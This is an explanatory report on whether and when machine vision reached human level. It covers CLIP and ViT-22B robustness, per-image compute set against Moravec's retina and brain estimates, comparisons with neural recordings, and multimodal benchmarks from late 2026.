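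A much larger gain came a year later with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a photograph, the program compares the photograph's list with the lists for sentences such as "A photo of a komondor", one for each category, and picks the closest. It computes the text lists once and stores them, so only the image network has to run on each new photograph.

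The best CLIP network correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs, the same as the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled photographs. On ImageNetV2 it scored 70.1%. An ImageNet-trained network of the same accuracy would score about 64%, based on a rough interpolation, new here, between the VGG-19 and ResNet-152 scores that Recht and colleagues reported. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore about six points, three times the best of the examples above. CLIP also scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, though 2.3 points of that came from using ObjectNet's own category names.

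The best CLIP network was also bigger than a ResNet-50, so its score alone doesn't show how much of its robustness came from training and how much from additional computing. But Radford and colleagues trained eight versions, the smallest built on a slightly modified ResNet-50, and all eight had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet-trained networks. Larger versions were more accurate.

They also kept the best image network unchanged and trained a new final layer on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets fell slightly, and ObjectNet accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, although the network still performed the same number of operations on each photograph.

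CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of these differences made it more robust. They found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50-based network on these photographs twice, once using CLIP's method with the Flickr text as captions, and once using the ordinary labels. The network trained on captions was less accurate (31.5% against 48.7% on ImageNet), and neither version was more robust than expected from its accuracy.

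For the opposite test, Fang and colleagues used 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP's method does produce robust networks. They compared CLIP with a network that learned first from the pictures alone and then from 1.7 million of them that a simple program had labeled by searching the captions for category names. The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 37.9% and 35.7% on ImageNet, and about equally robust. The researchers also tried over a hundred ways of wording the categories, and several training methods similar to CLIP's on ImageNet pictures. None of these explained the gain in robustness, which left the choice of training pictures as the remaining explanation.

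The networks in these experiments were far less accurate than the best CLIP, so the result may not fully apply to it. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do play a role, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. This dispute matters little for a hardware estimate, since pictures and captions are both part of training.

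Varied data adds to the computing needed for training rather than for running the classifier. CLIP processed 12.8 billion pictures in training, counting repeats, which would take 405 years at one per second, or about 40 years at Moravec's ten per second. Training the largest version's image network took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 600 times as much as training ResNet-152 (both conversions were calculated for this report).

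### People and newer networks on distorted pictures

The results above are for natural photographs, but the clearest human advantage had been on distorted ones. The Tübingen group repeated the distorted-image experiments with newer networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noise and blur, using the same viewing time and categories as before.

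The best networks now matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. More training pictures made the biggest difference. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures were more accurate than any ImageNet-trained network. One of them, a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures, needs no more operations than the ResNet-50 of 2015. This network and a larger one trained the same way came close to CLIP on the five sets where people were still ahead.

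Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, did better than convolutional networks even when both were trained only on ImageNet. A large vision transformer called ViT-L, trained on 14 million pictures, was more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets.

A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did "astonishingly" badly on the distorted pictures, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that small CLIP networks are robust, because the two tests measure different things. Radford and colleagues used natural photographs and adjusted for each network's accuracy on ImageNet, whereas Geirhos and colleagues measured plain accuracy on distorted pictures. Taori and colleagues had found little correlation between these two kinds of robustness. The network's size can't have been the whole problem, since a ResNet-50 with different training did well on the distorted pictures.

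All these gains may reflect more familiar test images rather than better generalization, since a training set of hundreds of millions of internet pictures probably includes sketches, grey pictures and odd angles. Radford and colleagues raise this possibility in discussing CLIP's results on MNIST, an old and easy test of handwritten digits. CLIP identified only 88% of the digits correctly, and a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels did better. Almost nothing in CLIP's training pictures resembled those digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization".

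That is a fair criticism of CLIP as a model of human learning, since people also cope with distortions they have hardly ever seen. But Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP had seen many of the exact distortions they used, so familiarity probably explains only part of its success. And if wide experience is enough for a task, a machine that has it doesn't need faster hardware.

### What ViT-22B and CLIP cost to run

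Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) increased both model size and training data in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. They trained ViT-22B on about four billion labelled images. In the test where shape and texture indicate different objects, the model classified images by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, the patches exchange information, and then the same weights process each patch. The cost is therefore close to the number of weights times the number of patches. ViT-22B has 48 layers, its lists are 6,144 numbers long, and each layer has 12 × 6,144² weights. For a picture of 224 pixels a side and patches of 14 pixels, the calculation (new here, like the other costs below) is:

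- weights: 48 × 12 × 6,144² ≈ 21.7 billion
- patches: (224 ÷ 14)² = 256
- work per image: 21.7 billion × 256 ≈ 5.6 trillion multiply-adds, or 11 trillion FLOP
- ten images per second: 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.1 times the whole-brain figure

However, the 87% comes from a version that takes images 384 pixels on a side. Each image has 27 × 27 = 729 whole patches, which raises the computation to 15.9 trillion multiply-adds per image. Comparing every patch with every other adds about 0.3 trillion. At ten images per second, this version needs 3.2 times the whole-brain figure.

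CLIP's best network has 24 layers and represents each patch of an image as a list of 1,024 numbers, so its layers have about 300 million weights. It takes images 336 pixels a side, divides them into 576 patches, and needs 191 billion multiply-adds per image, including those for comparing patches. The table assumes that the ViT-L that beat people on distorted pictures used patches 16 pixels a side.

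| Network | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Multiple of the retina figure | Share of the whole-brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures | 3.8 | 76 | 0.08% |
| ViT-L, 224 pixels | 62 | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| CLIP, best version, 336 pixels | 191 | 3,800 | 3.8% |
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 5,600 | 112,000 | 110% |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 16,200 | 320,000 | 320% |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 36,300 | 730,000 | 730% |

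ViT-L and CLIP fall within the range that Moravec's scaling gives the visual cortex, 750 to 10,000 times the retina figure, while ViT-22B is far above it. As with the system that reached a 4.94% error rate in 2015, ViT-22B's computing would count against his estimate only if the task required that much, and shape bias doesn't. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs in 2018 classified images by shape 81% of the time, six percentage points less than ViT-22B, using 76 times the retina figure.

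### What a larger network adds

Larger networks still do better. Djolonga and colleagues compared transformers of different sizes, all trained on large image collections. They fitted only the final layer to ImageNet and left the rest unchanged. Every network took 224-by-224-pixel images. The figures for computing use are new calculations.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | Multiple of the retina figure |
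|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | 80.2% | 46.0% | 88 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 84.2% | 56.0% | 350 |
| ViT-L | 86.7% | 63.8% | 1,200 |
| ViT-G | 89.0% | 69.6% | 9,600 |
| ViT-e | 89.3% | 71.5% | 20,000 |
| ViT-22B | 89.5% | 74.3% | 112,000 |

The last four networks score within three points of one another on ImageNet, but their scores span more than ten points on ObjectNet. Judged by ImageNet alone, the extra computing would seem nearly useless. Returns diminish on ObjectNet too. ViT-22B uses over five times as much computing per image as ViT-e, which was trained on the same pictures, but scores only 2.8 points higher.

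A change in training helped more than that. Djolonga and colleagues trained a text network to match ViT-22B's unchanged image network, instead of fitting a final layer to ImageNet, so that the model could choose among category names as CLIP does. It then scored 87.6% on ObjectNet with pictures 288 pixels a side, a size that requires 1.8 times as much computing as the whole-brain figure. ViT-e with a text network scored 84.9%, ten points more than the much larger ViT-22B scored with the ImageNet layer. Part of this gain probably comes from choosing among ObjectNet's own category names.

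The ViT-B with 16-pixel patches needs 17.6 billion multiply-adds per image, slightly fewer than VGG-19. Djolonga and colleagues report results for a version that had never trained on ImageNet, whose answers they translated into ImageNet's categories. It got 70.7% right on ImageNet and 62.9% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 7.8 points, compared with a drop of 12.3 points for VGG-19 in Recht and colleagues' tests. The two networks differ in design as well as training, but the more robust one did not use more operations.

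ViT-22B correctly classified 83.7% of the artificially damaged photographs in ImageNet-C, compared with about 39% for ResNet-50. A smaller transformer, a ViT-L with 32-pixel patches, scored 70.1%, so most of the improvement over ResNet-50 didn't require a network as large as ViT-22B.

Small networks can also be trained to imitate large ones. Djolonga and colleagues trained a ViT-B to reproduce ViT-22B's answers on altered versions of ImageNet's photographs. The ViT-B reached 88.6% on ImageNet, against 90.4% for ViT-22B at the same image size, with about a 290th of the operations. They report only its ImageNet accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of ViT-22B's robustness it kept. If it kept most of it, the number of operations ViT-22B uses would be an even poorer guide to the minimum needed for that robustness.

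### Gaps that were still open

Accuracy can match while the mistakes differ. If a person and a network each get 80% of the pictures right, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured "error consistency", the agreement beyond chance:

- error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

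If the observed agreement is 80%, the score in this example is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.38. A score of 1 would mean they always fail on the same pictures.

On 12 of the 17 sets, the best networks were more accurate than people, but their mistakes were still quite different from people's, and the more robust networks' mistakes were no more human-like. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes, and networks trained on large collections had narrowed the gap considerably. In 2023, the 560-pixel version of ViT-22B set a record for error consistency across the 17 sets. It needs about seven times the whole-brain figure, but nobody has shown that such high error consistency requires this much computing.

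ViT-22B was less human-like in another respect. In a test of how well networks predict which pictures look alike to people, it scored 64.9, well below the other networks compared and only slightly above its score before training, 62.3. The most accurate classifiers had tended to do worse on this test, and ViT-22B fit that pattern despite being trained on four billion pictures.

Networks also continued to use context as a shortcut. Vasudevan and colleagues attributed about 14% of the remaining ImageNet mistakes of a network with 3 billion parameters to misleading associations. One photograph showed a desk, a monitor and a mouse but no computer, and the network labeled it "desktop computer".

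Adversarial examples are harder to assess, because the gains of CLIP and ViT-22B described above were measured on pictures that nobody had altered to fool those networks. A standard defence is to attack a network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Training then takes more computing, but the trained network needs no extra operations to classify a picture. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s trained this way. Stronger adversarial training made the networks rely more on shape but cope worse with ordinary distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut the networks' accuracy by 50%.

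Taori and colleagues found a similar trade-off with video. Networks trained against attacks changed their answers less between nearly identical frames, and were 6.7 points above the line on one such test. But they were less accurate to begin with, and ResNet-50s trained this way still scored 8.5 points below ordinary ones on the same test. Small networks, at least, seem to lose accuracy when they are trained for this kind of robustness.

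General multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, aren't necessarily closer to human vision either. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias in many of them. One version of a model called InstructBLIP went by shape 68% of the time, well above the early classifiers but below ViT-22B. Using a larger language component raised or lowered shape bias by a few percentage points, with no clear pattern. GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. OpenAI hasn't published its size, so its operations per image can't be worked out. Multimodal models have improved a great deal since then, and some of these gaps may have narrowed.

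## Does classifying photographs count as human-level vision?

By the ImageNet contest's scoring, networks matched people at classifying photographs in December 2015, but this is only one visual task. People also use vision to judge depth and motion, understand the layout of a scene and guide their movements. Machines were still well behind people on broader tests in late 2026. On one set of questions about images and video clips, people got 93.1% right and the best model got 53.6%. Moravec had this broader kind of vision in mind, since he wanted robots that could find their way around a room.

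### What would a machine have to do?

AI Impacts treats the ImageNet result as a dated milestone on a fixed task, so anyone can check the date and the task can't be redefined after a machine succeeds at it. By its timeline, programs took more than 14 years from the first attempts to match an untrained person, in 2012, and three more years to surpass a trained one, in 2015. AI Impacts limits the claim to ImageNet and notes that few people practise this task, so nobody knows how well the most talented would do with training.

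Kate Storrs, who studies vision using neural networks, thinks that classifying photographs leaves out most of what seeing involves. Open Philanthropy's record of her interview with Carlsmith, *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), describes naming the main object in a picture as "a tiny portion of what the visual system can do". People also see a three-dimensional space they could move through, and the position, material and use of the objects in it. Storrs guesses that the brain needs this description before it can recognise anything. The University of Auckland's *Take 10 with... Kate Storrs* gives the example of being led into a room blindfolded. Within a few hundred milliseconds of the blindfold coming off, you know how big the room is, where the light comes from and which parts of the floor you could walk across, and ImageNet has no labels for any of these.

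Brain damage provides some of the best evidence that naming objects is separate from other visual abilities. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues mention patients who have great trouble identifying objects but can still reach for and handle them. Other patients can recognise an object while it stands still but lose sight of it when it moves. If people can lose one of these abilities and keep another, a machine could presumably have one without the other.

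The 1,000 categories are also few by human standards. Carlsmith cites estimates that people can tell apart up to 30,000 kinds of object and know about 5,000 faces. People also recognise particular things, such as their own mug. Storrs doubts that anyone can count human categories, because people can divide up what they see in whatever way suits the moment.

Storrs also warns against overrating human vision. People don't see sharply or in colour at the edge of their view, though it feels as if they do. According to Bowers and colleagues, the area of sharp colour vision is about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. A machine wouldn't need to analyse a whole scene in full detail to match human vision.

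A more serious problem for the broad definition is that nobody has a complete list of what vision includes. Without one, a machine can't be shown to meet the broad definition, though it could meet the narrow one. Carlsmith can't see where to draw the line between recognising a dog and recognising a "dog that I love", which seems to involve more than sight. Similarly, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argue in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that scientists often don't know which human functions a network should reproduce, such as seeing optical illusions, so they can't say what would count as a failure.

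### Do classifiers work like the visual system?

A stricter definition would require a machine to see the way people do. The definition matters for Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing, because he bases it on a classifier and has to assume that the classifier does some share of the visual cortex's work.

To measure the resemblance, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and to a network, and record how strongly the animal's neurons respond. They then find the combination of units in one layer of the network that best reproduces each neuron's responses, and use it to predict the responses to pictures they had held back. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, which limits how good any prediction can be. A common form of the score allows for this:

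- score = correlation between predicted and recorded responses ÷ highest correlation that the noise allows

A 2014 result described by Carlsmith made this method popular. Yamins and colleagues used a network trained to recognise objects to predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. The network explained 48.5% of the variation that any model could explain, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. In a 2016 review, Yamins and DiCarlo reported that networks better at recognising objects also predicted these responses better. They suggested that object recognition has only a few solutions that are easy to learn, and that the brain and the networks arrive at similar ones. If so, every gain on ImageNet would also bring networks closer to human vision.

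The trend didn't last. An early analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and success at predicting these neurons, but the link was already weaker among the best classifiers. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, then tested 135 networks on new recordings and found that the more accurate networks tended to predict them worse. The new data were limited to 95 neurons from two monkeys that saw 14 pictures each, and the neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces. But they found the same decline in three other sets of recordings from Brain-Score, a public collection of such tests.

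Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. AlexNet scored below that, and ResNet-50 scores a few points above it. Linsley et al. think the most accurate networks succeed partly by using clues that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

Training seems to be the main cause. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks, including VGG-16 and a version of ResNet-50, to base their answers on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others. Only the training changed, so the finished networks need no more operations than before.

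Newer results make even the decline uncertain. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that the match with the brain keeps improving among the most accurate classifiers, only more slowly. The disagreement may come from different methods, since the 2025 analysis traced the best match at each level of accuracy, while the 2026 paper averaged over brain regions. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different networks get about the same score on recordings from people. By one common measure, the best networks predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain does. Because so many different designs score well, we can't use these scores to determine which of them sees as people do.

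Bowers and colleagues objected to these scores while the scores still distinguished between the networks. The pictures in such tests vary in many ways at once. Faces, for example, have similar shapes but also similar colours and textures, so a network that relies on colour could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments in which researchers change one feature at a time, for instance by replacing photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score includes data from an experiment of this kind by Geirhos and colleagues, but it averages the results over all conditions, which hides the differences between them. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the networks explain almost none of the findings of a century of research on human vision. They also doubt that the visual system evolved mainly to classify objects.

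The journal published replies alongside the article. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that current networks fail many psychological tests, but pointed out that such failures often don't last. For example, some networks had largely lost the preference for texture by 2023. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, attributed the failures to the training data and learning algorithms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework for psychologists to study the whole of cognition as well as single effects. Several others argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process photographs, which the older psychological models can't do.

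In their response, Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to give up on networks, and called the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Their example was JIM, an older model that recognises only simple line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together. They complained that two replies by leading researchers had addressed none of their concerns.

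The objection to averaging is sound, and a high Brain-Score is weak evidence that a network works like a brain. But the failures that Bowers and colleagues list don't rule out building one that does. Some controlled experiments have since favoured the networks. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* describes one in which experimenters varied what vision researchers call the energy of an image, and people and networks reacted the same way. The paper notes that the similarity may come from the images themselves rather than from a shared mechanism.

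A network doesn't have to resemble the brain to be useful for a hardware estimate, since Moravec cared only about what a program could do. It could fail all of these comparisons and still see well enough for a robot. Even a perfect match with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex wouldn't show that a network can judge distances.

### Why a retina budget doesn't set a test score

Moravec measured machine vision by what it let a robot do, such as follow a road or map a room while moving through it, and neither task requires naming objects. A classifier doesn't output distances, so ResNet could win the ImageNet contest and still be useless for such tasks.

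The retina-based estimate doesn't use error rates, and people with equally good eyes can get very different scores on ImageNet. After practising, Karpathy made far fewer mistakes than his labmates. Practice taught him to recognise dog breeds, but presumably didn't change how much work his retinas did.

The retina also handles a continuous stream of images, and their order matters because some of the fibres signal motion. A classifier that labels ten frames of video per second treats each as a separate photograph, so shuffling the frames would change only the order of the labels. Multiplying the classifier's operations per frame by ten gives a rate that we can compare with Moravec's, but the classifier still doesn't detect motion.

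Even the rate of ten images a second is partly arbitrary for classification. People move their eyes about three times a second, according to Bowers and colleagues, so only about three of Moravec's ten images are new views. If a classifier had to label each new view once, ResNet-152 would need 22.6 billion × 3 ≈ 68 billion FLOP/s, or 68 times the retina figure instead of 226 (calculated for this report). Three images a second is a reasonable rate for naming objects, but too slow for catching a ball.

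A test that matched the retina estimate would use live video, set a time limit for each frame and score output signals such as edges and movements. A test that matched Moravec's estimate for the whole visual cortex would also cover recognition, depth perception and tracking. ImageNet tests part of recognition and sets no time limit.

### Four candidate milestones

The date on which machines reached human-level vision depends on which of these tests we choose:

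| Milestone | Test | Date reached | What would dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 parity | Five guesses per ImageNet photograph, against one person's 5.1% error | December 2015 | A stronger human baseline, such as a team of experts |
| Parity with corrected labels | One guess, with every correct label accepted | 2020 to 2023 | Better-prepared people, or scoring that penalises obvious blunders more heavily |
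| Parity on unfamiliar photographs | People and networks on the same pictures of a kind the networks haven't trained on | 2021 on average for distorted pictures, no firm date for ordinary ones | Evidence that the training set contained similar pictures |
| General visual understanding | Questions about images, video and space that people find easy | Not reached by November 2026 | A model that matches people on new questions |

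The claim that classifiers match human top-5 accuracy is well supported when the comparison is with Karpathy. Bowers and colleagues report that 29 of the 38 teams had an accuracy above 95% when the contest ended in 2017, so by then the result no longer depended on one company's system. The team of experts that Karpathy imagined might still have beaten ResNet in 2015, but nobody has assembled such a team.

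With corrected labels, the date when networks matched people depends on whether the comparison is with the average person or the best one. The best network of 2020 was about level with the average of Shankar and colleagues' five people, which was 95.2% on the original photographs (a new calculation). Networks overtook the best of the five in 2022. In the 2025 study, Linsley and colleagues used the same corrected labels to compare a large collection of networks with the five people, and found 111 networks within the margin of error of human accuracy and four above it. All four belong to a family called EVA, and one of them, EVA-02, came out in 2023. A sceptic could still object that counting all mistakes equally hides the networks' more obvious blunders.

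It is harder to say when networks matched people on unfamiliar photographs, because few studies have tested people and recent networks on the same ones. In Shankar and colleagues' 2020 test, even the lowest-scoring person did slightly better than the best network on the new photographs. Networks have improved a great deal since then. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, Carlsmith mentions a 2020 network that had the right label among five guesses 80% of the time, and by 2023 ViT-22B was right 87.6% of the time with a single guess. The best networks have probably now caught up with people on photographs like these, but confirming it would require testing people on the same photographs.

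For distorted pictures, the date is that of the large vision transformer that beat people on average in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 tests. It may have trained on similar pictures, which wouldn't matter to someone using it in a robot but would make the result weaker evidence of generalisation.

### Multimodal models in late 2026

A program with general visual understanding must be able to answer more than one kind of question. The obvious candidates are multimodal models, which take in pictures or video and reply in words. In 2024, papers such as *Vision language models are blind* reported that models of the time failed at very simple visual tasks. Those models are long out of date and newer ones do better, but two tests from late 2026 still showed large gaps.

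*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about what a scene implies but doesn't show directly, 288 with images and 234 with video clips. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person in a video stops chasing a bus. Twenty people and 25 models answered in their own words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for the best model from each of three companies.

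| | People | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 93.1 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Images | 94.1 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 47.2 |
| Video | 91.9 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Causes and events over time | 97.0 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 37.5 |
| Social | 89.1 | 46.1 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| Abstract and contextual | 89.2 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 48.4 |

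Some of these questions test social knowledge more than sight, and Guo and colleagues left out questions that anyone could answer by looking closely at one spot. Still, the best model trailed people by 41 points on the physical and spatial questions, where social knowledge hardly matters. Of the 8,573 wrong answers the researchers sorted by cause, 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the way it faced, 41% from a wrong inference about something out of view, and only 5% from faulty logic. GPT-6 Astra got 6.6% right without the pictures, so it clearly relied on them.

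The selection of questions favoured people. Only 522 of 3,466 drafts passed three rounds of review, and every reviewer had to agree on the answer. That helps explain why people scored 93%, but not why the models scored so much lower on questions with such clear answers.

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested more basic visual skills: counting, tracing lines, reading text and telling mirror images apart. They kept only questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that were already easy for models. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, with a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right.

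That total is a poor measure of everyday accuracy because of the last step in the selection. ImageNet-A has the same flaw. The differences between tasks are more informative. GPT-6 Astra solved 93% of the questions about grids, 84% of those about tracing lines, 80% of those about mirror images and 57% of those about directions and points of view. It solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, though that was the best counting score of any model.

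One counting task is to find how many rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra's three guesses were 56, 78 and 121. A patient person who zoomed in would get the right answer, but that is very different from seeing at a glance. A picture of an animal hidden in zigzag stripes is a better example of a failure of vision. People see a panda, but four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered cat, tiger or fox, apparently because they relied on details such as the ears and stripes and missed the overall outline. This resembles the early classifiers' reliance on texture, though a single picture doesn't show how common the problem is.

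The models are improving quickly. On Guo and colleagues' questions, OpenAI's Sol series scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6, 31.2% with GPT-6 and 46.6% with GPT-6.1. Neither paper tested the flagship models released in November 2026, so the gap may already be smaller.

Even a perfect score on both tests wouldn't meet Moravec's standard, because neither requires a machine to move through a room or keep up with live video. GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of about 2,900 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning before answering each of Guo and colleagues' questions. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, that takes 29 seconds, during which Moravec's robot would have received 290 more images to process.
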